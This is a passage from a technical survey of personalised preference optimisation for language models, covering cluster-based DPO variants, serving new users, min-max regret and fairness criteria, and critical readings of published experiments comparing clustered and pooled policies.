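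The method infers no clusters, and each client needs comparisons of its own. Jiang and Sarkar tested it on DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, using five clients with 120 pairs each. After 80 rounds, the clients' models correctly predicted between about 75% and 85% of the choices in the training data. Each client had gone through its 120 pairs eight times by then, at three steps per round and four pairs per step, so some of the accuracy may be memorisation.

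A developer who holds all the data centrally can use the same division for inferred clusters, training one adapter on each cluster's data and a shared base model on everyone's. Jiang and Sarkar's adapters start at zero, so every cluster would begin with the same policy. The developer would therefore have to start with a rough grouping of users, as with EM-DPO, and refine it as the adapters diverge.

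### Shared parts, separate parts and data

The table includes DPO with a cluster label in the input, which adapts GDPO's second part to inferred clusters.

| Method | Shared | Separate or conditional | Data for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix-DPO | The network below the heads, or nothing if the experts are full copies | A head or full policy for each expert, with fixed weights | Comparisons, without user identifiers |
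| MoE-DPO | As in Mix-DPO, plus the gating network | A head or full policy for each expert, with weights predicted from the prompt | Comparisons; user metadata if the gate uses it; source labels to prepare the gate in the published test |
| GDPO | The whole model, within one group of people | A belief that the model writes before its response | A distribution of beliefs for each prompt, and pairs with belief labels |
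| DPO with a cluster label | The whole model | The label in the input | Comparisons, with known clusters or with user identifiers from which to infer them |
| P-GRPO | The whole model | Running reward statistics for each cluster, used only in training | Cluster labels, prompts with user information, and a reward for every generated response |
| MiCRo | A frozen reward model and the router | Small reward heads | Unlabelled comparisons, and about 50 with a stated context for each quality |
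| Federated DPO with adapters | The base model | A private adapter for each client | Each client's own comparisons, which stay with the client |

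## Serving new users and users whose cluster is unknown

Training produces responsibilities only for the users in the training log. For a new user, the developer has to choose a policy based on a few comparisons or none.

### Placing a new user from a few comparisons

The E-step of EM-DPO also works for new users. The developer freezes the cluster policies and takes the clusters' shares as the user's first responsibilities $\gamma_k$. After each choice, the developer multiplies each responsibility by the probability that the cluster's policy gives to the choice, and rescales the results to add up to one. Here is an example with three clusters:

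| Comparison | Probability of the user's choice under each policy | Responsibilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| First | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 63%, 28%, 9% |
| Second | 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 43%, 46%, 11% |
| Third | 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 | 29%, 62%, 9% |

The likelihood rule in ClusterDPO, the method of Park and colleagues, ignores the share of users in each cluster. This matters most for users with few answers. Suppose one cluster contains 85% of users and the other 15%, and a new user makes one choice that the larger cluster's policy gives a probability of 0.3 and the smaller cluster's policy gives 0.7. The likelihood rule puts the user in the smaller cluster, although the probability that they belong to it, given their choice and the clusters' shares, is only 29%.

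Scoring responses takes little compute compared with generating them. With four cluster policies and ten comparisons, the developer needs the log-probabilities of 20 responses under five models (the four policies and the reference policy), which takes 100 passes through a model. If every new user answers the same starter questions, the developer can compute these log-probabilities once, store them, and then place each user with a few multiplications.

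A good first question for a new user is a choice between two responses, one from the policy for each of the two most likely clusters. The policies tend to rank these responses differently, so the choice helps identify the user's cluster, and at least one of the responses probably suits the user.

Responsibilities always add up to one, even if none of the clusters fits. Suppose one cluster's policy gives each of a user's 20 choices a probability of 45% and the other's gives each 35%. The first cluster's responsibility is 99.3%, yet its policy predicts this user's choices worse than a coin toss. The developer should also check how well the chosen policy predicts the user's choices, and use a global policy if it predicts them poorly.

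### The cost of a wrong assignment

When a user's cluster is uncertain, the developer can serve the policy with the lowest expected regret. The expected regret of policy $j$ is $\sum_k\gamma_kR_{kj}$, where $\gamma_k$ is the probability that the user belongs to cluster $k$ and $R_{kj}$ is the regret of cluster $k$ under policy $j$. The chosen policy may differ from the most likely cluster's policy because some mistakes are worse than others.

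Suppose people who want long answers lose 4 units of reward when they get short ones, because they miss information they need, while people who want short answers lose only 1 unit when they get long ones. The short-answer policy is the better choice only if the user's responsibility for the short-answer cluster exceeds 80%, so a user at 70% should get long answers for now. As before, comparing the two losses assumes that both groups choose equally noisily for a given strength of feeling.

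Picking a policy at random for each response, with the responsibilities as probabilities, cannot reduce expected regret below that of the best single policy. There is a better way to combine policies. The objective from which DPO starts has an exact solution when the reward is the average of the clusters' rewards, weighted by responsibility:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\gamma_k}.$$

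When a user's cluster is uncertain, the cluster policies can be combined by raising each policy's response probabilities to the power of the probability that the user belongs to that cluster, multiplying the results and normalising. This favours responses that all the likely clusters find acceptable. For example, if one policy gives short, medium and long answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, another gives them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the user is equally likely to belong to either cluster, the combined policy gives a medium answer 38% of the time. Choosing between the two policies at random gives one 30% of the time.

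The developer can approximate the product by averaging the policies' log-probabilities for each next token. This requires running every policy for every response, so four clusters take about four times the computation of one. Routing to a single policy avoids the extra computation, and is the obvious choice once one cluster's responsibility is close to 1.

### CARD: from the cluster to the individual

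Once a user has been assigned to a cluster, the developer can adapt that cluster's policy to the individual. *CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this with 128 numbers per user. The method learns from text that users have written, so they do not have to compare responses.

CARD converts each user's past writing into an embedding, groups the embeddings with k-means, and trains a LoRA adapter on the texts of each cluster's members. It then builds preference pairs in which the preferred response is what the user wrote and the rejected one is what the cluster's adapter writes for the same prompt. Both texts have the same subject, so the pair mostly reflects how the user's style differs from the cluster's.

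These pairs train a vector $\lambda_u$ for each user and two matrices, $P$ and $U$, that all users share. At each step of writing, CARD changes the model's scores for the next piece of text from $\ell$ to

$$\ell+b\,U\big(P(h)\odot\lambda_u\big).$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $b$ sets the strength of personalisation. $P$ reduces the state to 128 style features, $\lambda_u$ strengthens or weakens each one, and $U$ turns the result into changes in the scores. If $\lambda_u$ is zero, the user gets the cluster's model unchanged. For a new user, CARD finds the nearest cluster and fits only $\lambda_u$.

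Song and colleagues tested CARD with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six tasks that involve reproducing real people's writing. CARD came first on 10 of 12 measures. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with the real text, for the news headline task.

| Version | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.146 |
| Cluster adapter only | 0.148 |
| User vector only | 0.207 |
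| Both | 0.218 |

By this measure, the cluster adapter alone adds almost nothing. But human raters scored its headlines 72.7% higher than the unpersonalised ones, and a language model judge scored them 66.7% higher. Word overlap may miss much of what makes a text feel personal. The full method needed little history, reaching about 0.216 with five past texts per user and peaking at about 0.219 with ten.

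This may work poorly for a chatbot, because people may not want answers in the style of their own messages. Someone who types six-word questions may want long answers. A developer could instead train the same vector on the user's comparisons, starting it at zero. With only a few comparisons, training would need a penalty to keep the result close to the cluster policy, since ten choices cannot reliably determine the vector's 128 numbers.

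The privacy benefit also needs checking. Song and colleagues say that CARD keeps the user's raw history out of the prompt, but their formula for the prompt includes that history.

### Min-max regret for users who supply nothing

A visitor without an account may never compare two responses. Their responsibilities then stay equal to the clusters' shares, and the product of policies becomes the best policy for the average reward of the whole population. It may still serve a small cluster badly. Chidambaram and colleagues propose choosing the policy that keeps the largest regret of any cluster small. The regret of cluster $k$ under a policy $\pi$ is

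$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Both terms use the implicit reward of the cluster's own policy. The first is the average reward of that policy's responses, and the second is the average reward of the responses from $\pi$. The unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both and cancels, so the calculation needs no reward model. The objective is

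$$\min_\pi\;\max_k\;\big[R_k(\pi)\big]_+ +\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Regret can be negative because the cluster's policy gives up some reward to stay near the reference policy, and another policy may stray further.

Optimising this directly is expensive. At every step, the policy in training has to write new responses, and all the cluster policies have to score them. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore use a lightweight version in their experiments:

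1. Give each cluster a weight $w_k=1/K$, and start from the reference policy.
2. Give each user in the log the weight $\sum_kw_k\gamma_{i,k}$, and train on a few batches of comparisons with the weighted DPO loss.
3. Measure each cluster's regret under the new policy.
4. Raise the weights of clusters with high regret, and return to step 2.

In step 4, the published algorithm makes each new weight proportional to $\exp(\eta R_k)$, with $\eta=0.01$. Taken literally, this barely changes the weights. If one of four clusters has a regret of 3 and the others have none, its weight rises from 25% to 25.6%, and the loss stays close to pooled DPO. Such updates usually multiply the previous weight by the exponential, so that regret accumulates. The same cluster would then reach 38% after the experiment's 20 rounds if its regret stayed at 3. The cumulative form is probably the better one to implement.

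The first round of generation and scoring took about an hour, and each later iteration took 15 minutes, for a total of about six hours on the eight GPUs that trained the cluster policies.

### A game over mixtures of the cluster policies

Chidambaram and colleagues also give a version that trains no new policy and instead uses fixed probabilities for choosing among the cluster policies. The developer samples responses from every policy, scores them under every other, and fills in the matrix of regrets $R_{kj}$ from the routing rule above. Finding these probabilities is then a zero-sum game. One player chooses the mixture of policies, and an opponent tries to maximise regret by choosing the clusters on which it is measured. An extra row of zeros lets the opponent choose a regret of zero when all the others are negative.

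In the example with losses of 4 and 1, suppose the developer serves the long-answer policy with probability $w$. People who want short answers then lose $w$ on average, and people who want long answers lose $4(1-w)$. The larger of these losses is smallest when the two are equal, at $w=0.8$, where both groups lose 0.8. With uniform mixing, the long-answer group would lose 2, and if the developer always served long answers, the short-answer group would lose 1.

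With more clusters, the paper's algorithm starts both players at equal probabilities. Each player repeatedly shifts probability towards the options that have done well, and the average of the mixtures approaches the solution. After $T$ rounds, the error is at most on the order of $\log K\log T/T$. The rounds involve only a small matrix, so they take almost no time.

A mixture can only alternate between existing policies. If a medium-length answer would give each group a regret of 0.5, a newly trained policy could achieve a worst regret of 0.5, lower than any mixture in the example. Switching policies within a conversation would also feel erratic to users, so it would be better to draw one policy per conversation.

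### Worst-cluster regret in the experiments

Chidambaram and colleagues compared the lightweight version with pooled DPO and with uniform mixing of the cluster policies, using the simulated users from their clustering experiments.

| Regret of | Min-max regret, lightweight | Uniform mixing | Pooled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, cluster 1 | 0 | 2.84 | 0.78 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, cluster 2 | 0 | 2.61 | 0 |
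| GlobalOpinionQA, cluster 3 (worst) | 1.73 | 3.54 | 3.18 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, cluster 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MPI, cluster 1 | 0 | 5.98 | 0 |
| MPI, cluster 2 (worst) | 3.44 | 6.26 | 4.14 |
| MPI, cluster 3 | 0 | 4.44 | 0 |
| MPI, cluster 4 | 1.74 | 4.80 | 1.46 |

Compared with pooled DPO, the method cut the worst regret by 46% on the polling questions and by 17% on the personality phrases. On the personality phrases, it also made the fourth cluster slightly worse off. Uniform mixing had the highest worst regret on both datasets, so a developer who has trained good cluster policies can still do worse than pooled DPO by serving them at random.

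The paper attributes the polling regrets to the four countries. But it also reports four regrets for the personality data, which had only three types of user, so the figures probably describe inferred clusters. If so, a low regret means that the policy scores well on the implicit reward of a cluster's own policy. If the cluster policy is overconfident, its rewards are too large, and min-max regret gives its cluster too much weight.

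Part of the gain may also come from longer training. Twenty rounds of 250 batches, each with 32 comparisons, make more than three passes over the polling data, whereas the settings for EM-DPO list one pass. The paper does not report results from repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the 17% improvement is due to chance.

### Group robust DPO with known groups

If the log labels each comparison with the user's group, the developer can protect the worst-off group without inferring clusters. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest of the groups' DPO losses:

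$$\min_\pi\max_g\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g),$$

where $\mathcal D_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. The prompt includes the group label, so the result is one shared model that depends on group membership. It still needs a label when it serves someone.

Each training step draws one comparison from the log. If it comes from group $g$ and has loss $l$, the algorithm multiplies the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta lN/N_g)$, where $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons come from that group. It rescales the weights to add up to one, then takes a gradient step on the comparison's loss, multiplied by $\alpha_gN/N_g$. A group with a tenth of the data supplies about a tenth of the draws, but the factor $N/N_g$ multiplies each by ten, so size alone does not put the group at a disadvantage. With two groups, $\eta=0.01$ and constant losses of 0.5 and 0.8, the weights move from 50%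 each to about 43% and 57% after 100 steps.

When only the model's final layer is trained, the loss is convex, and Ramesh and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Their proof does not cover fine-tuning a whole network.

In its first test, on 300 synthetic comparisons from two groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO and than a version that only corrected for group size. The advantage was largest when the groups differed both in size and in the responses they compared.

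They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. This test used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. Over five runs, the robust version lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-off country, and narrowed the gap between countries. The preferred response was always the country's most popular answer, so the test did not cover disagreement within a country.

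A group can have a high loss even when it is well served. If members of one group choose a given response 60% of the time, even a perfect model of them has a loss of 0.673, compared with 0.367 for a group that chooses it 88% of the time. Group robust DPO keeps raising the weight of the first group even if no policy could predict its choices better. Using regret avoids this by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group. Ramesh and colleagues also note that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances the two.

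### The max-min criterion and its unknown constants

The MaxMin-RLHF method of Chakraborty and colleagues looks at each group's reward instead of its loss or regret. Following an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, it solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_k\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

*MPO* (2025), which proposes a way of combining policies that takes less compute, points out that this generalises the more familiar weighted sum of rewards. Choosing the weights that minimise the weighted sum turns it into the max-min objective.

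Shirali and colleagues object that preference data cannot support this criterion, because the max-min policy depends on constants added to each type's rewards, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Suppose one type of user gives short and long answers rewards of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min policy writes each kind half the time. Adding 10 to both of the second type's rewards does not change that type's choices, but the first type is now always the worse off, so the max-min policy writes only short answers.

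Their proposition applies to any rule $f$ that scores a response from the types' rewards for it. If $\mathbf r_1$ and $\mathbf r_2$ are the lists of the types' rewards for two responses, adding any list of constants $\mathbf c$ to both must not change how $f$ ranks the responses. According to the proof, if there are enough possible responses, the difference $f(\mathbf r_2+\mathbf c)-f(\mathbf r_1+\mathbf c)$ can depend only on $\mathbf r_2-\mathbf r_1$. Under mild conditions, only an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) has this property. The proposition also rules out Nash social welfare, which multiplies the types' rewards. Among weighted sums, Shirali and colleagues favour the plain average over users.

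### The case for fairness

This objection does not apply to min-max regret, which subtracts the reward that a group would get from its own policy, so the constants cancel. The proposition does not cover min-max regret because a response's regret depends on more than the rewards of that response. Shirali and colleagues note that the proposition does not cover Borda count for the same reason.

A drawback of using regret is that a policy's regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the developer in the example has to choose one policy. The long-answer policy has the lower worst regret (1, compared with 4 for the short-answer policy). Now add a third policy that gives the short-answer group 5 more units than short answers do, but gives the long-answer group 20 fewer than long answers do. The short-answer group's regret rises to 5 under short answers and 6 under long ones, so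 the short-answer policy now has the lower worst regret. The third policy reverses the choice between the other two, although its own worst regret of 20 rules it out.

The main disagreement is about how much the majority should give up. Suppose 95% of users want short answers and 5% want long ones, with the same losses of 1 and 4. Always writing short answers gives the lowest average regret, at 0.2, but the minority lose 4 each. Under the min-max mixture, everyone loses 0.8, which cuts the minority's loss by four-fifths but quadruples the average. The mixture implicitly weights the short-answer group at 0.8 and the long-answer group at 0.2, whatever their true shares.

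Min-max regret is easier to justify when the minority's loss is serious, such as missing information about a medicine, than when it is a matter of style. A large regret in the model may only mean that the group chooses very consistently, so it does not prove serious harm. Shirali and colleagues allow disadvantaged people to be given more weight. A developer can do this openly by fixing the weights in advance, which keeps the objective affine.

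### Correcting DPO towards the average reward

Pooled DPO does not generally maximise average reward. Shirali and colleagues reduce the error by adding another term to the predicted probability:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)\;\approx\;\sigma(h)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V(y_1,y_2).$$

Here $h$ is the policy's implicit reward for $y_1$ minus that for $y_2$, $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the sigmoid, and $V$ is the variance estimate from linked comparisons. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. It is 0 in ordinary DPO and 1 in the theory.

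In the earlier summary example, plain DPO predicts that the medium summary beats the short one 41.7% of the time when the policy has the correct margin, but the true rate is 50.3%. With a variance of 3.56, the correction raises the predicted rate to 48.9%.

Even so, the correction might not fix the ranking. The formula gives 50% at $h=0$ whatever the variance. For a single pair, the correction can reverse the order that DPO learns only if $\alpha V$ is greater than 4, so $\alpha$ must be above about 1.12 in the summary example. This may help explain why larger values of $\alpha$ worked better in the paper's artificial environment of 40 prompts. The corrected policy there already favoured the right responses at $\alpha=1$, and more strongly at higher values. The approximation also assumes that tastes are roughly symmetric around their mean. Tastes in the 70/30 population are not, and the correction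 overshoots, predicting that 55% of users choose the short answer over the long one when 65% do.

### Learning only from unanimous comparisons

An exact method needs much richer data. Shirali and colleagues assume the developer can get one answer from every user type on every pair of responses. They look for a consistent loss, meaning one that, with unlimited data, is minimised by the policy with the highest average reward.

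The solution is to keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. If $\Delta r_u$ is type $u$'s reward for $y_1$ minus its reward for $y_2$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose }y_1)}{P(\text{all choose }y_2)}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta r_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta r_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta r_u\Big).$$

Among unanimous answers, the log-odds therefore equal the average reward difference times the number of types, $n$. The loss for a unanimous choice of $y_1$ is $-\log\sigma(n\,h)$, which is the DPO loss with a larger $\beta$. Pairs with any disagreement have zero loss.

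In the summary example, all three types choose the medium summary over the short one 2.5% of the time, and all three choose the short one 6.9% of the time. The short summary wins 73% of the unanimous answers, so the loss ranks it first, as average reward does. But the loss discards the 91% of the data where the types disagree. Unanimity is rarer with more types. If ten types each chose at random, they would all agree on only 0.2% of pairs.

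The researchers tested the loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on their chatbot conversations, relabelled for three length preferences. The policy's implicit rewards agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous comparisons. The researchers did not have to discard data because they repeatedly sampled the three user types' answers to each pair until all three agreed, which a developer cannot do with real people.

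Separate reward models did much better on the same test. One trained in the ordinary way on anonymous comparisons agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of pairs, and one trained on the unanimous answers agreed on 93.9%. In this experiment, using a reward model raised agreement far more than using the consistent loss did.

Shirali and colleagues prove that a consistent loss must ignore every pair on which user types disagree if there are more than three types, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference policies. A developer who wants to use those pairs must either use an approximation, such as the corrected loss, or learn each type's rewards separately.

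As the practical solution, Shirali and colleagues recommend training a reward model for each user type, averaging their rewards, relabelling the comparisons with the average, and running DPO once on the new labels. A developer who already has cluster policies could replace the reward models with the policies' implicit rewards, weighted by each cluster's share. Any errors in the clusters would carry over into the labels. The result is a single model, which needs a quarter as much compute to run as combining four policies for every response.

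## Measuring the gain over a single global policy

Training and serving a policy for each cluster costs more than using one pooled policy, so a developer needs to know how much better the clustered policies serve users. Published comparisons are hard to interpret because the clustered and pooled models often differ in other ways too, such as training time or parameter count.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

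The pooled policy and the cluster policies should get the same amount of training. EM-DPO runs five rounds of DPO, and if each round continues from the last one's policies, every cluster policy trains on the comparisons five times. A pooled policy trained on them only once would be at a disadvantage unrelated to clustering. Chidambaram and colleagues don't report how many training steps they gave their pooled baseline.

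Four policies also have four times as many parameters as one policy of the same size, and enlarging the pooled model might give some of the same benefit. A useful control is to divide users into four random clusters and train a policy on each. These policies have the same total size as the real cluster policies, and each has a similar amount of data, but the random clusters contain no information about taste. Policies trained on the inferred clusters should do better than both the random-cluster policies and the pooled policy.

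The test should use people who took no part in training and assign them to clusters as the finished system would, using a few of their comparisons. Suppose the right cluster's policy is 4 percentage points more accurate than the pooled policy at predicting a user's choices, and the wrong cluster's policy is 4 points less accurate. With perfect assignment, clustering gains 4 points. If 13% of users are in the wrong cluster, as in the earlier example with 32 comparisons each, the gain is 3 points. With four comparisons each, 30% are in the wrong cluster and the gain is 1.6 points.

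Averages can hide losses, so the results should cover every group separately.

### EM-DPO on polling questions

Chidambaram and colleagues ran the closest published test of the main question, using simulated users from four countries. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent, with the average reward margin in brackets. The last column shows results weighted by each country's share of users.

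| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 68.1 (0.61) | 73.2 (1.14) | 75.4 (1.19) | 75.4 (1.19) | 73.9 (1.09) |
| K-means, then DPO | 70.2 (0.75) | 71.8 (1.23) | 74.7 (1.31) | 76.5 (1.16) | 74.1 (1.16) |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 (0.85) | 71.5 (1.47) | 74.7 (1.56) | 76.7 (1.62) | 74.2 (1.46) |
| DPO with true labels | 70.3 (0.73) | 74.0 (1.30) | 73.8 (1.23) | 77.9 (1.18) | 74.8 (1.15) |

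On average, EM-DPO's accuracy in predicting choices is about 0.3 percentage points higher than pooled DPO's. Accuracy rises by 2.9 points for Britain, the smallest group, and 1.3 for Pakistan, but falls by 1.7 for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico.

Chance could easily produce an average difference of this size. If the researchers again used 256 evaluation examples, each country's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Comparing two policies on the same examples removes some of the noise, but if 10% of the examples are ones that exactly one policy gets right, the standard error of the average difference is still about 1 point, three times the observed gain. The Mexican results also suggest a lot of noise, since pooled DPO did better there than a policy trained on a large amount of correctly labelled data.

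The policies with true labels show how much clustering could have achieved. They used each user's actual country and had more data, but improved on pooled DPO by only 0.9 points, compared with a gain of 16 points from true labels in the experiment with opposite personalities. On most of the polling questions, the four countries probably agree about which of two answers is more popular, so one policy can predict the choices of all four.

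Random variation in the simulated answers also limits the accuracy of every method. Asked about using the army against drug traffickers, 84% of Mexicans supported it, 13% opposed it and 3% gave no opinion. A model given these exact percentages would always predict the more popular of the two answers being compared. It would be right whenever the simulated user drew "support" (84%), and also when the user drew "oppose" and the randomly chosen rejected answer was "no opinion" (6.5%). Its accuracy would therefore be 90.5%. The limit is lower on more evenly divided questions.

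### Larger margins without better rankings

The improvement looks much bigger when measured by average reward margin, but overconfident predictions increase this margin, so it can rise without any improvement in accuracy. The average margin under EM-DPO is a third higher than under pooled DPO, and well above that of the policies trained with true labels.

The scoring also favours methods with several policies, because it uses the highest average margin that any of a method's policies achieves on a country's own evaluation data. Pooled DPO has only one policy, so its score doesn't benefit from this selection. Suppose four policies all have a true average margin of 1.10, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the four measurements will be about 1.20 on average, although the policies are equally good. In practice the policies are tested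 on the same examples, so their errors would be partly shared and the bias would be smaller. Choosing each country's policy on one half of the data and measuring its margin on the other half would remove this bias.

Choosing a policy this way also uses the country labels, which the clustering algorithm is supposed to do without. The result shows that one of the policies suits British users, but not that the system would assign that policy to a British user.

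These data seem unlikely to contain the hidden structure within countries that Chidambaram and colleagues suggest as the explanation. The simulated users drew their answers from their country's percentages. If the draws were independent, two users from the same country differ only by chance and in which questions they received, so there are no lasting differences in taste for EM-DPO to find.

### Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO on generated reviews

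Bohne and colleagues compared their mixture methods with pooled DPO by scoring the models' text. In the Mix-DPO test, they scored new film reviews with the same three automatic rules used to label the training comparisons.

| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mix-DPO, three heads | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Mix-DPO, weights fixed at one third | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
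| Mix-DPO, three full models | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

Mix-DPO with shared parameters improved sentiment and grammar but made the reviews less informative. All three differences are several times the standard errors (at most 0.008), but these don't include variation between training runs. Using three full copies of the model more than doubled the grammar score, but it also tripled the number of parameters relative to the baseline.

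The loss of informativeness may come from how the heads were combined. Separately, the three heads scored 0.396, 0.394 and 0.342, all higher than the mixture's 0.326. Picking one head at random for each review would give an average of about 0.377, which is higher than the pooled score. The mixture may have scored lower because the heads were mixed at every word, which can produce text that none of them would write alone.

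For personalisation, the scores of the separate heads are more relevant than those of the mixture. A user who cared only about sentiment would do best with the second head, which scored 0.720 against 0.610 for pooled DPO. The best heads for informativeness and grammar scored 0.396 and 0.267, against 0.363 and 0.216 for pooled DPO. These gains depend on the developer already knowing which head to give each user, and they share the bias that comes from choosing the best of several policies on the test data.

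In the MoE-DPO test on film and book reviews, the sentiment score rose from 0.603 with pooled DPO to 0.639 with MoE-DPO for films, and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. When the gating network stayed frozen after its initial training, the scores were 0.638 for films and 0.709 for books.

Since this test included no opposing tastes, the improvement must have come from something else, such as the extra parameters or heads specialising in different subjects. An improvement over a single policy therefore does not by itself show that a method has found different tastes. A control with the same number of heads but randomly assigned comparisons would show how much of the gain depends on the assignment.

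A later poster by the same group, *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues), describes a test closer to personalisation. The group trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts and response pairs from UltraFeedback-Personalized. GPT-4 chose responses on behalf of four user types, who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. The poster reports that MoE-DPO achieved higher win rates with GPT-4o as the judge, but gives no figures. The honesty and truthfulness types may rarely have disagreed, because the two values sound so similar.

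### P-GRPO against a global version

Wang and colleagues provide more informative controls, although their method, P-GRPO, uses reinforcement learning instead of comparisons. The table shows how accurately an eight-billion-parameter model picked a user's next film from four options, and the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
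| GRPO | 71.9 | 12.5 |
| P-GRPO, one cluster | 73.0 | 10.1 |
| P-GRPO, ten random clusters | 72.0 | 18.4 |
| P-GRPO, ten k-means clusters | 75.7 | 11.3 |
| P-GRPO, 20 k-means clusters | 75.7 | 6.9 |
| P-GRPO, 50 k-means clusters | 74.1 | 26.9 |

P-GRPO with ten clusters is 3.8 points more accurate than GRPO. Elsewhere the paper reports 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO in a test with four films, a difference of 2 points, and doesn't explain why these figures are lower. P-GRPO was still more accurate when the researchers offered up to 11 films in that test.

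The version with one cluster uses past rewards but treats all users alike, so it separates the effect of using a long history from the effect of clustering. The history accounts for 1.1 points of the 3.8-point gain, and clustering accounts for the remaining 2.7.

Random clusters give a rough idea of how much the results vary between training runs. If labels are random, every cluster has the same distribution of rewards, so the method should behave almost exactly as it does with one cluster, yet the two runs differ by 1 point in accuracy and by more than 8 points in the gap between clusters. The 2.7-point benefit of clustering is larger than this variation, but the differences among five, ten, 15, 20 and 25 clusters (75.2% to 76.1%) are not. The reduction in the gap from 12.5 to 11.3 points is also too small to show that P-GRPO treats groups more equally. Wang and colleagues report a p-value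 of 0.009 for the gain in accuracy over GRPO, but their test accounts only for chance in the choice of test questions, not in training.

They also tested two other methods that account for differences between users. Stratified GRPO, which compares rewards only within the current batch and cluster, reached 73.7% accuracy. Variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a vector of hidden preferences for each user, reached 75.3%, close to P-GRPO, but the gap between its best-served and worst-served clusters was 23.2 points.

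The results for written text are less consistent. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open language model, chose P-GRPO's book reviews over GRPO's 68% to 70% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt, but chose P-GRPO's song descriptions only 50% to 55% of the time. A second language model judge gave similar results, with 67% to 75% for the reviews and 53% to 56% for the descriptions. The users didn't judge the texts. Training lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 0.6 points.

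Wang and colleagues also varied how much the clusters overlapped, by changing the invented personas behind their synthetic song reviews. As the personas became more alike, P-GRPO's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.61. They interpret this as the method reverting to ordinary GRPO when groups are hard to separate. But they give no GRPO scores for the same personas, so the reward may have fallen because the reviews became harder to match.

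The same experiments include GDPO, in which the model writes a belief before its response. GDPO scored lower on ROUGE-1 than the global GRPO policy on all three writing tasks with both base models. On book reviews with the larger model, for example, GDPO scored 0.499, GRPO 0.608 and P-GRPO 0.614. This comparison strongly favours the two reinforcement learning methods, because their training reward included ROUGE scores. The experiments also leave out plain DPO, so they don't show whether conditioning on groups helped or harmed a model trained on pairs.

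### Real users and a global reward model

Unlike the tests above, the benchmark in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses real people's choices between chatbot responses. It covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of preferences about chatbot responses. The median user supplied seven comparisons in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM.

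The researchers filtered the data to favour personalisation. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, and only prompts on which tastes could reasonably differ. They also kept only the comparisons on which five language model judges disagreed strongly, although judges can also disagree because two responses are equally good.

They then tested three personalised reward models, PAL, VPL and GPO. PAL is the closest to clustering and describes each user by weights on a small set of typical preferences. GPO predicts a user's choices from examples of their earlier ones. The global model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with no information about the user. The table shows the percentage of test users' choices that each model predicted correctly, with Llama models of three and eight billion parameters.

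| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| GPO | 53.9 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| Global | 69.0 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Global with personas | 69.0 | 67.3 | 61.5 | 63.1 |

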